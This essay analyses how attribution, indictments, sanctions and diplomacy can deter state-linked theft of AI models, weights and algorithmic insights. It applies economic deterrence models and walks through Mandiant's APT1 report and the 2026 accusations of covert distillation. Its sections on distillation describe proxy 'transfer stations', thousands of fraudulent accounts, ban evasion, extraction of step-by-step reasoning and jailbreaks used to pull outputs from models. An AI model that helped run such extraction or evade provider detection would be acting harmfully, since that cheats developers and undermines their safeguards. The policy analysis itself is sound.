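# Attribution, indictment and sanctions as deterrents to state theft of AI technology

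## State theft of AI technology and the idea of punishing it

State theft of AI technology occurs when a foreign government, or a person or company acting for it, takes an AI developer's models, designs or know-how. Officials and journalists often use the phrase more loosely for any theft that might benefit a foreign state. Governments try to prevent such theft by helping developers protect their technology and by threatening those responsible with exposure, prosecution, sanctions or diplomatic trouble. In most public cases, the victims are American companies and the accused are Chinese.

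### What a thief can take

The most complete way to steal an AI model is to copy its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the working model. The thief then has the model without the cost of training it. Weights are a set of files, so a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers. But Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* counts 38 ways that attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, could try to steal them. The paper summarises a study that the security company's chief executive co-wrote with the research organisation RAND.

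Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A year of such progress is worth roughly as much as tripling one's computing power, which gives some idea of what a rival would gain by stealing it. Insights are harder to secure than model weights because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

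A thief may also want chip designs, or the hardware and software that connect thousands of chips to train models. The former Google engineer Linwei Ding took secrets of this kind. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the chip blueprints in the case were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its reliance on Nvidia's chips.

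The last item is a model's outputs, the answers it gives to users. Developers sell these to almost anyone with an account, but a competitor who collects them in bulk can train another model on them.

### Three routes

An insider already has permission to open files that an outsider would have to break in to see. Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to his personal cloud account over about a year, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China*. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report for the Washington think tank ITIF, calls insiders the most damaging channel of Chinese economic espionage. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence and weaknesses in staffing and procedure as highly feasible ways in for every class of attacker, from the least capable to the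 most. Some of these leaks involve no disloyalty, as when an employee says too much at a conference.

In a network intrusion, hackers break into a developer's computers remotely, without needing an insider, and copy what they find. They often route the attack through servers in several countries to hide its origin.

Covert distillation does not require breaking into a provider's systems. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. Originally, a small "student" model learned from the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigned to each possible answer. The term now also covers training a model on a stronger model's replies to a large number of questions, or having the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. Covert distillation does this at scale, against the provider's terms and behind false or borrowed identities. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies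 Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, accused six Chinese companies of it. The advisory describes a grey market of proxies, or "transfer stations", that pass requests along so that the provider cannot see who is sending them.

### The dispute over distillation

Lawyers broadly agree that copying files from an employer or a hacked server can be theft of trade secrets, but they disagree about distillation. The three agencies call it legitimate and useful in research, and it is common among American developers. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, cites Elon Musk's admission in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another. Any complaint therefore has to rest on how the Chinese companies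 carried out the distillation.

Sokhansanj finds that most of the available legal categories do not fit distillation. Copyright protects a developer's code, which distillation does not copy, and does not cover a model's answers because they have no human author. *From Prompt to Clone* (Philipp, 2026) also concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law. Patent law does not fit either, because collecting answers does not by itself reproduce a patented method.

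Whether trade-secret law applies is less clear. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, and Sokhansanj objects that anyone with an account can see the model's answers. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the opposing theory that the secret is everything the model has learned, at a cost of billions of dollars, and that the owner has released it only through controlled access. On this theory, millions of answers together would reveal something that no single answer does. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a partial precedent, a US appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes that were individually public. Sokhansanj distinguishes the case because the quotes came from a proprietary database and the case also involved copied software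 code.

He concedes that the argument would change if distillers were obtaining material that ordinary users never see, such as a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July 2026 he saw no evidence of that. Two months later, the agencies' advisory listed the extraction of step-by-step reasoning among the companies' tactics. If providers hide this reasoning from customers, the trade-secret claim would be stronger by his own test. No court has settled the question, and Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, says the law is not clear.

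Distillers usually break the provider's terms of service, and Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* treats contract as the main legal issue. But breach of contract is not theft, and since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling it is generally not a computer crime either. Using false accounts and repeatedly evading bans may be a computer crime. Sokhansanj thinks these are the clearest wrongs in distillation, and under current law he is probably right. Some commentators do not draw these distinctions. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, writes simply of attacks that steal American capabilities. OpenAI, for its part, defends its own training on other people's copyrighted work as fair use, which, as Winston & Strawn's *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft* notes, makes it awkward for the company to call similar conduct theft.

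### How close the state stands

A theft can benefit a country without being committed by its government. Under international law's Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control (Siebens and Pytlak, *Beyond Denial*, 2025). Real cases vary widely in how much the state was involved.

An intelligence officer's operation to steal AI technology is clearly state theft. In China, the Ministry of State Security handles most civilian foreign intelligence, and its officers may recruit an insider or order a hack. If investigators can show that such an officer was behind a theft and acting on duty, they have shown that the state was involved.

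Contractors make it harder to establish a state's role in a theft. A freelancer may steal on a government's orders, or steal first and look for a buyer afterwards, and the two look much alike to the victim. In August 2026 US agencies warned of one such hacking group, QTFY, which NSA (2026) describes as "China-linked" and as trading malicious software within freelance hacking networks, though its reported targets were military systems and critical infrastructure, not AI technology.

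Companies have their own commercial reasons to steal, whether or not the state subsidises them. On 24 November 2026, a Brooklyn jury convicted the telecoms company Huawei of fraud, breaching Iran sanctions and conspiring to steal trade secrets (Robinson, 2026, *Brooklyn jury convicts Huawei of trade-secret conspiracy and Iran sanctions crimes*). None of those offences requires proof that the Chinese state gave an order. Similarly, the distillation advisory alleges that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that officials directed them. Officials' knowledge can still matter, because states have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. However, whether distillation is such an act is at least as uncertain as whether it is theft.

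The individual who merely hopes for state money is the furthest removed from the state. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty* records that Ding applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai and promised in his application to help China catch up in computing infrastructure. In August 2026 the trial judge nonetheless threw out his economic-espionage convictions but left those for theft of trade secrets standing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

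Some analysts would disregard how closely a thief is tied to the state. China has had a national strategy of "military-civil fusion" since 2014, which is meant to share technology between the armed forces and civilian industry, and ITIF infers from it that anything a Chinese entity obtains will strengthen the country militarily. That may be a sensible assumption for a defence planner, but where technology ends up is little evidence of who ordered its theft. Punishment cannot make a government call off a theft it did not order, and at most can press it to police its own citizens.

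### Punishment and denial

Deterring someone means persuading them that an act will bring them more harm than benefit. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye describes the two classical ways to do this, threatening to punish the act and denying the gains from it.

A heavy lock on a bicycle is deterrence by denial, because a thief expects to fail or to spend so long on the lock that the bicycle is not worth the effort. A camera, with police who follow up what it records, is deterrence by punishment, because the thief could take the bicycle in seconds but expects to be punished later. The deterrent effect of punishment should depend on the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that anyone imposes it.

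Unlike denial, which works against known and unknown thieves alike, punishment depends on attribution, the work of establishing who carried out a theft. Attribution can go wrong. Nye recalls that when hackers took 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang. A threat of punishment also has to be believable. Siebens and Pytlak stress that the other side must think the government making the threat is both able and willing to carry it out. Both are in doubt with state theft, since the thief may live in a country whose police will never hand him over.

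AI developers can also take denial measures. The September advisory recommends that they subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, to make those answers less useful. Stronger security against spies is more burdensome. At the upper levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, researchers would work in isolated facilities and accept limits on their travel and communication. Nye also expects the military and intelligence services of a major power to get through most defences at least some of the time, and the case for punishment starts from these limits of defence.

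### The instruments

Companies can investigate a theft and sue over it, but only governments can impose the heavier penalties, and they have four main ways to punish theft.

- They can name the thief. Public attribution is the announcement of who carried out a theft, and it works on reputation as well as warning other possible victims.
- They can bring criminal charges. An indictment is a formal charge, which in US federal cases comes from a grand jury. The crime of theft of trade secrets needs no link to a foreign government and carries up to ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen, but prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit.
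- They can impose sanctions. Blocking sanctions freeze a party's property under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from dealing with it. The Commerce Department's Entity List stops exporters from sending listed parties US-controlled goods and technology without a licence. A law of January 2023, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant trade-secret theft.
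- They can apply diplomatic pressure, by raising thefts with the other government, suspending talks or seeking a promise to stop, such as the one that China's president Xi Jinping gave in 2015.

### Spying for security and spying for profit

Nearly every government outlaws espionage at home and practises it abroad. Siebens and Pytlak argue that states avoid punishing it severely because they do not want their own spies to face the same penalties.

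Washington's answer has been to divide the field. It accepts that states steal secrets to protect their security and holds that they may not do so to help their companies compete. The rule binds American agencies too, at least on paper. A presidential directive quoted by Rascoff (2015), in *Norm Against Economic Espionage*, lets them collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies, and expressly not to give American firms a commercial advantage. (The crime of economic espionage, despite its name, draws a different line. It depends on whether a foreign government benefits, whatever that government wants the secret for.)

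Nye notes that China and other governments did not separate commercial spying from other spying until the 2015 promise. OODA Loop's *Will the United States Ever Accept That Cyber Espionage Is Vital* gives the reasoning: where the state owns and runs much of the economy, and the ruling party's survival depends on growth, commercial advantage is a matter of national security. Even if that reasoning is self-serving, a rule that suits a country of private companies may look less neutral from Beijing.

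AI is hard to fit into this division, even as the United States defines it. The same weights can serve both customers and military planners, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the protection of algorithmic insights as both a commercial and a national-security concern. Read literally, the directive would let an American agency take a Chinese developer's secrets to judge what its models could do in a war. A Chinese agency that copied American weights could give the same reason, and a Chinese company could be selling access to the model soon afterwards. The rule depends on the purpose of the theft, which outsiders can only infer, and the stolen files would be identical either way. Describing frontier AI as a strategic asset helps American officials justify heavy penalties for stealing it, but it also makes the theft look more like the kind of spying that states have long tolerated.

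## How penalties enter a thief's decision

Threats of punishment are meant to change the decision to offend, which economists usually model as Becker (1968) did in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, criminals have the same basic motivation as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different things. Nye applies much the same reasoning to governments.

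### The calculation

For a would-be thief of an AI model, Becker's comparison comes down to one line. Theft pays when

qB > C + a·r·L

where

- B is the benefit of a successful theft, such as the research and training the thief no longer has to pay for
- q is the chance that the theft succeeds
- C is the cost of the operation, which the thief bears whether or not it succeeds
- a is the chance that the victim's government attributes the theft to the thief
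- r is the chance that the government responds, once it has attributed the theft
- L is the loss that the response inflicts.

The left side is the thief's expected gain, and a·r·L is the expected penalty. Better security lowers q or raises C, which is deterrence by denial. Punishment deters only through a, r and L, and because these are multiplied together, the expected penalty is zero if any one of them is zero.

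Becker's offender compares the crime with his best alternative, so B is only what the thief gains beyond what he could have built, bought or downloaded lawfully. A penalty that cuts a country off from technology can therefore make its next theft more worthwhile. Nye gives an extreme case of a penalty that provoked the other side. An American embargo on exports to Japan made the Japanese fear strangulation, which was part of the reason they attacked Pearl Harbor.

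A theft can hurt the thief even if nobody identifies him. When a victim publishes an intruder's code, others can patch the flaw it exploited, and the intruder loses a tool that may have been expensive. Nye also describes "entanglement", in which two economies depend on each other so heavily that an attack on one hurts both. Entanglement may restrain a state from bringing down a power grid, but it does little to protect a model, since copying files leaves the victim's economy running.

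### A worked example

In an invented case, a stolen model would be worth $1bn to the thief, a round number and not an estimate for any real model. The attempt would cost $20m and have an even chance of success. The victim's government would correctly attribute eight thefts in ten, but would act on only one in ten of those.

The expected gain is $500m and the cost is $20m, so punishment has to outweigh the remaining $480m. The chance of punishment is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%, so the loss needed to deter the theft is $480m ÷ 0.08, or $6bn. The other rows of the table change one or two of the assumptions.

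| Invented case | q | a | r | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | $6bn |
| Perfect attribution | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | $4.8bn |
| Government responds half the time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $1.2bn |
| Much better security | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.1 | $375m |
| Better security and more frequent response | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $75m |

Perfect attribution makes little difference here because the government rarely acts on what it knows. Security makes the most difference. If the chance of success fell to 2%, the expected gain would only match the cost of the operation, and the theft would not pay even without punishment. A state can try again, but each attempt costs another $20m and risks exposure again. The last row illustrates Nye's view that a threat of punishment and an effective defence can together influence even a major intelligence agency.

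The thief has to estimate these quantities, and deterrence depends on his estimates even if they are wrong. He can estimate r from what the government has done before. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter on making military threats persuasive, observes that nations sometimes bluff and sometimes threaten sincerely and then change their minds. A thief who has watched several thefts go unpunished will discount the next warning, whatever the government's reasons for holding back.

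Estimating a is harder because, according to Nye, attackers can never be sure how good the other side's forensics and intelligence are. Governments often want to preserve this uncertainty, since revealing how they identified a hacker can ruin the method for future cases. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it did not at first disclose all its evidence, and many technical experts were sceptical. The doubts eased after a press leak suggested that American agencies had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a sensitive source. If a government secretly gets better at attribution, that may help it punish the next theft, but it cannot deter thieves who do not know about the improvement.

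### Certainty and severity

A 10% chance of losing $6bn and a 50% chance of losing $1.2bn have the same expected cost, but a thief may not fear them equally. Becker wrote the offender's expected utility as

EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the chance of conviction, and U converts money into satisfaction. If the offender is indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pf, and pf corresponds to a·r·L in the formula above. An offender who dislikes risk is deterred more by raising the penalty, and one who likes risk is deterred more by raising the chance of conviction. People with experience of the courts told Becker's generation that the chance of conviction mattered more. If they were right, Becker reasoned, offenders must on balance like risk.

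Rare but heavy punishment is attractive because catching more offenders requires spending on police and courts, while a longer sentence has no such obvious cost. Becker also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is very high. Governments may likewise be reluctant to inflict a $6bn loss on a major trading partner, in which case raising L lowers r.

Research on ordinary crime mostly suggests that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of punishment, as Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, a review of that research. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crime had no apparent effect on homicide. In Florida, offending barely fell when young people turned 18 and came under the far harsher adult courts. California's "three strikes" law lowered arrest rates by about 20% among people who faced a drastic sentence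 for their next serious conviction, but the cost of the imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. An experiment with people who had not paid court fines found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated them to pay. Nagin takes this result as a reminder that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows.

These findings do not transfer directly to state theft. Apprehending a burglar means taking him into custody, but investigators can identify a foreign intelligence officer by name and photograph while he continues in the same job. A high value of a may therefore deter much less than a high arrest rate. Nagin treats certainty as a chain of probabilities (arrest, conviction after arrest, and so on) and sees no reason why equal improvements at each stage should deter equally.

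Nagin's account of informal penalties may apply better to state theft. An arrest can bring censure from friends and family and loss of standing, whatever the court later decides, and Nagin suggests this as one reason why certainty matters so much. If being named similarly harms a state or company, it suffers that harm whether or not the accusing government goes on to act. In the invented example, a $100m loss of reputation on being named would add $80m to the expected cost of the theft, as much as another $1bn of sanctions would add.

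The formula also leaves out time. Tyler (2025) ranks the speed of punishment below its likelihood but above its severity as a deterrent, although Nagin considers the theory on speed ambiguous. Delay probably matters more for stolen AI than for most stolen goods. A model loses value as newer ones overtake it, so the thief gets most of the benefit early, while a prosecution or sanctions decision may take years.

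### Whose calculation it is

"The thief" in the formula may be several parties who gain and lose different things. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an insider receives $2m for copying the $1bn model. The prospect of ten years in an American prison may easily outweigh $2m, especially if he lives where American police can arrest him, as Linwei Ding did in California. If he is imprisoned, the state that wants the model only has to find someone else. It could offer the next insider $20m and still gain far more than it spent.

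A company with foreign customers, suppliers and bank accounts has much to lose from sanctions or a large fine, but an intelligence agency has almost none of these things. If its chiefs are promoted for what they collect, a fine on a technology company or a tariff on furniture exporters will hardly trouble them. Penalties on a whole country affect its leaders through lost growth and quarrels with trading partners, but they also fall on many firms that stole nothing. They deter an agency only if the leaders connect the damage with the agency's thefts and restrain it.

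The same penalty can also affect individuals differently. *Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (Nguyen, 2022) studied American indictments of hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea whom the United States was unlikely to arrest. Nguyen finds that such charges tend to deter people who hack for status or thrills, but not those who do it for money. She accepts that nobody has rigorously proved that the indictments reduced attacks. If her pattern holds, a criminal charge would be more likely to deter an ambitious researcher than a contractor motivated by money.

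### When the defender may blame the wrong party

Failed attribution can let the thief escape, but it can also lead investigators to accuse someone innocent, and the fear of doing so affects how they respond to everyone. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem mathematically. Several potential attackers face one defender, and at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack. The defender sees an unreliable signal of whether an attack took place and who carried it out, then decides whether to retaliate and against whom. She gains from hitting the guilty party and loses from hitting an innocent one, so she retaliates only when she is sure enough that her target is guilty.

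A defender can make three kinds of mistake. She can perceive an attack that never happened (a false alarm), miss a real one (a detection failure), or blame the wrong attacker (a misidentification). The Pentagon misidentified an attacker in 1998, when it attributed a series of intrusions to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

If the cost of suffering retaliation is set at 1, attacker i strikes when his benefit exceeds

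Σ (πᵢˢ − π₀ˢ)·rᵢˢ

added up over every signal s that suggests an attack. Here πᵢˢ is the chance of that signal if he attacks, π₀ˢ is its chance if nobody does, and rᵢˢ is the chance that the defender then retaliates against him. The subtraction matters. What deters him is the extra risk of punishment that comes from attacking, so a country that expects sanctions whether or not it steals has little reason to hold back.

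Attackers also influence one another. When one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that attacker more after any attack and the others less, so the others attack more too, in effect hiding behind the aggressive one. American authorities say that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. In AI theft, the obvious country to hide behind is China. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) describes a hypothetical case in which someone steals the plans for a fighter jet in an intrusion that seems to come from China but that others could have faked.

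In the early 2000s, in the thefts known as Titan Rain, hackers stole helicopter specifications, flight-planning software and the schematics of a Mars orbiter from American networks. Investigators traced the attacks to internet addresses in China but did not establish who was behind them. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes the lack of American retaliation to this uncertainty.

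Better attribution usually strengthens deterrence in the model. Reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks, provided that the defender can identify who carried out the newly detected attacks. But Baliga and colleagues found two improvements in attribution that can weaken deterrence.

Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the attackers are hard to identify. In one illustration, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers, and Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks. Israel takes four in five of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes half. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look like Saudi attacks. Because Iran can no longer trust a signal that points to Saudi Arabia, it stops retaliating after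 one, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Signals pointing to Israel then become less reliable too, because more of them come from Saudi attacks. Iran ends up never retaliating, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

Seeking too much certainty can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the United States at least sometimes retaliates when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, and can find it in a quarter of their attacks. It now always retaliates when it finds the snippet. But when the snippet is missing, American officials have more reason to suspect a false alarm, so they retaliate less often than before. In one numerical example, this raises the chance that North Korea attacks from 1/4 to 1/3. A government that comes to expect courtroom proof may likewise become reluctant to act on evidence it once would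 have accepted.

These two results undercut the common assumption that every advance in forensics makes punishment a stronger deterrent, but neither is a good argument against monitoring at AI companies. In the model, detection only guides retaliation, whereas a developer can also lock out an intruder it discovers. The results also assume that attackers know how good the defender's detection is.

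The choice of penalties can backfire in a similar way. In the model, adding a harsher penalty always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender in doubt may use the mild penalty where she would otherwise have used the severe one. Governments face this temptation when they can respond to a theft by issuing a press release or indicting someone they will never arrest.

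The defender does better if she can commit in advance to how she will retaliate. All the attackers then attack less, although she may retaliate less on ambiguous evidence than she would without the commitment. On paper, PAIPA's mandatory sanctions are such a commitment. Baliga and colleagues add that a defender should aim her threats at the attackers who are easiest to deter, meaning those whose attacks are easy to attribute or who respond most to a slightly greater risk. These are not necessarily the most aggressive attackers.

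### Whether states calculate at all

The reasoning so far treats a state as one person with a budget. Nye objects that governments are "complex organizations" whose parts see the same losses and gains differently. Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry, for example, may disagree about what risks are acceptable. An agency might steal a model because collecting foreign technology is its job, without anyone weighing the model's value against the possible sanctions. Deterrence has also often failed because leaders misread one another's threats.

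Becker assumed only that people tend to offend less when the expected penalty rises. He expressly did not assume that they have perfect knowledge or calculate rapidly. Within a government, officials who would be harmed by an action can bring that harm into the decision by arguing about it. In 2009, by Nye's account, China's army urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank.

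That reply is convincing for decisions that reach the top of a government. Selling the dollars would have been a public act with obvious drawbacks, and the bank had a chance to object. Officials who represent exporters or diplomats may never hear of a covert theft before it happens, and then a penalty on the country changes nothing until its leaders decide to control the agency responsible. For routine theft, the formula is more useful for identifying which changes would help than for predicting what a given state will do.

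### Stopping a theft under way

Deterrence applies to a theft that has not yet begun. Making someone stop a theft already under way is compellence, a word that seems to have originated in Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (Arms Control Wonk, 2017). War Room, a US Army War College publication, describes compellence as using threats to force an enemy to do something he does not want to do, or to stop something he has started.

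Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. Suppose that the thief in the worked example has already spent his $20m and broken into the network, raising his chance of success from 50% to 90%. Carrying on is now worth $900m to him. With the same 8% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be $11.25bn to make him stop, compared with $6bn to deter him at the outset. This assumes that he escapes punishment by stopping. If he will be punished anyway for the break-in, the threat gives him no reason to leave. The government making the threat therefore has to say what must stop and by when, and convince him that it will hold back if he complies.

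Once a thief has copied a model's weights, a threat can no longer stop the theft. A government can press him not to use or share the weights, but it would struggle to check whether he had complied. A threat can achieve more against covert distillation, which depends on a continuing supply of the model's answers. It could still reduce how many answers the distillers obtain, but it can prevent less with each batch they collect.

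## Naming the thief in public

To attribute a theft, investigators collect technical traces, add intelligence from other sources and judge how sure they are of who did it. Officials or company executives then decide whether to publish the finding, which is a political choice.

### From traces to an accusation

A network intrusion leaves traces such as the intruders' code, the servers that controlled it, the hours the intruders worked and the language settings of their machines. An intruder can rent a server abroad or reuse another group's code, so investigators look for several traces that are consistent and would be hard to fake together.

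Distillation leaves different traces because the distiller is a customer. The provider can see each question, the account that sent it and how that account paid. But the account often belongs to a proxy service that resells access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore looks for volume and repetition. A single request that the model act as an expert data analyst is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

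Traces usually lead to a machine or an account. Investigators need other information, some of it public, to connect that machine or account to an organisation. Anthropic matched metadata from the requests with the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, and compared the timing of another campaign with the product plans of the Shanghai company MiniMax. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages, recruit informants and break into a suspect's network. Only they are likely to find out whether a government ordered a theft, because an order leaves no trace on the victim's computers.

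The next step is to judge how strong the case is. *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, defines three levels of confidence. High confidence means the evidence is beyond reasonable doubt and no other explanation is reasonable. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, with only a circumstantial case for the alternatives. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points one way, but large gaps remain.

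A single accusation may contain several judgements that deserve different levels of confidence. A provider's records can be good evidence that a laboratory collected a model's answers. They are weaker evidence that the laboratory trained a particular model on those answers, since the provider cannot see how they are used, and they are no evidence that a government knew about either.

In *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021), Florian Egloff and Max Smeets treat the decision to publish as separate from the investigation. They advise a government to consider the value of its intelligence, what publication would reveal, how serious the incident was, its relations with the accused state and with allies, and what it is prepared to do next. They conclude that more public attribution is not always better. A government needs a consistent aim but still has to weigh each case. Its possible aims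 can also conflict, because technical detail makes a warning more useful to other victims, while protecting a source usually means publishing less.

### What naming costs each side

When a victim exposes a hacking group, the group may have to replace its tools and servers. Distillers lose accounts, which are much cheaper to replace. Anthropic found that when it banned an account, the proxy network replaced it with another.

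An accused company may also lose customers, partners and investors who do not want to depend on a business that could soon face sanctions. The accusation can make the company's achievements look less impressive too. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer whose R1 model made it famous in early 2025, had published a training cost of $5.6m for the model on which R1 was built. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called that figure misleading because it left out the true cost of data that DeepSeek had obtained by distillation.

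A public accusation also reveals something about how the accuser detected the theft. When Anthropic announced that it had noticed synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, it told distillers what to vary next time. But it published only an approximation of a suspicious prompt, and it did not name the individual DeepSeek researchers to whom it had traced some accounts. A government that names a culprit also comes under pressure to act, since inaction would weaken its next threat.

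Accusers also invite scrutiny of their own conduct. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. When it complained about distillation five months later, Elon Musk asked how anyone dared to steal what Anthropic had stolen from human programmers. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) quotes his remark.

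### Mandiant and Unit 61398

The model for accusations of this kind is *APT1*, a report that the American security company Mandiant published in February 2013. Mandiant accused the Chinese army's Unit 61398 in Shanghai, and therefore the state itself, of stealing hundreds of terabytes of data from at least 141 organisations since 2006.

Mandiant had watched the intruders connect to their attack servers 1,905 times. In more than 97% of those sessions, they used internet addresses registered in Shanghai and computers set to simplified Chinese. The company combined this with public information about the unit's mission, staff and premises, including a document in which China Telecom discussed laying special fibre-optic lines for it. Mandiant said the only other explanation it could think of was that a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers had been doing the same kind of work for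 years just outside the unit's gates. It released more than 3,000 technical indicators so other companies could search their own networks for the group.

China's defence ministry replied that the report lacked technical proof and that hackers routinely hijack other people's internet addresses. Such hijacking is common, but it does not explain years of consistent behaviour from one district of one city.

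Mandiant had worried that publication would make it lose the ability to watch the group, and it expected reprisals. After publication, the intruders went quiet and removed their tools from victims' networks. By May 2013, according to Mandiant's assessment for *The New York Times*, they were attacking many of the same victims from new servers, at 60% to 70% of their earlier level. Exposure had forced them to spend time and money rebuilding, but they judged the thefts still worthwhile. A year later, American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers.

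### The developers' accusations in February 2026

OpenAI had privately raised concerns about distillation since shortly after R1 appeared, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it put them in a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities" of American laboratories and reporting "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences. In a passage quoted by The News International, OpenAI attributes the activity to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. The accusation is against a company and relies on OpenAI's description of what it saw. Mahmood, who works for the America First Policy Institute, a research institute sympathetic to such complaints, adds in his testimony to Congress that DeepSeek's own paper on R1 described using external data to improve the model. Using such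 data does not show that anyone obtained it by deception.

Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three laboratories. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and broke the total down.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What Anthropic gave as grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request data that led to specific researchers |
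| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the traffic. In some requests, it asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. In others, it asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to avoid those subjects. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic detected it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

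Anthropic claimed high confidence in all three attributions and said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It shared technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and authorities but did not publish them, as Mandiant had, so outsiders can assess its reasoning but not its data. In the same post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it had long supported. That interest is a reason to read its policy conclusions with care, but it hardly explains why the request data would match Moonshot's senior staff.

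Anthropic wrote that foreign laboratories, some subject to the Communist Party's control, could pass distilled capabilities to armies and intelligence services. It did not allege that any government had ordered the campaigns. When TechInformed reported the story, none of the three laboratories had replied publicly to Anthropic or journalists.

### The White House takes up the charge

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies memorandum NSTM-4, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. It accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" using proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. According to Fudan University, Kratsios also proposed exploring ways to hold those responsible to account. He promised to share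 intelligence with American AI companies, so the companies, which could make the most use of the details, would receive them privately while the public got a description of tactics.

The memorandum accused organisations based in China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* called them "China-backed", and its headline accused China itself, so one day's coverage turned a charge against companies into a charge against a state. A more specific State Department cable to American embassies named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and told diplomats to raise the matter with their hosts. Beijing replied that China had developed its AI through self-reliance.

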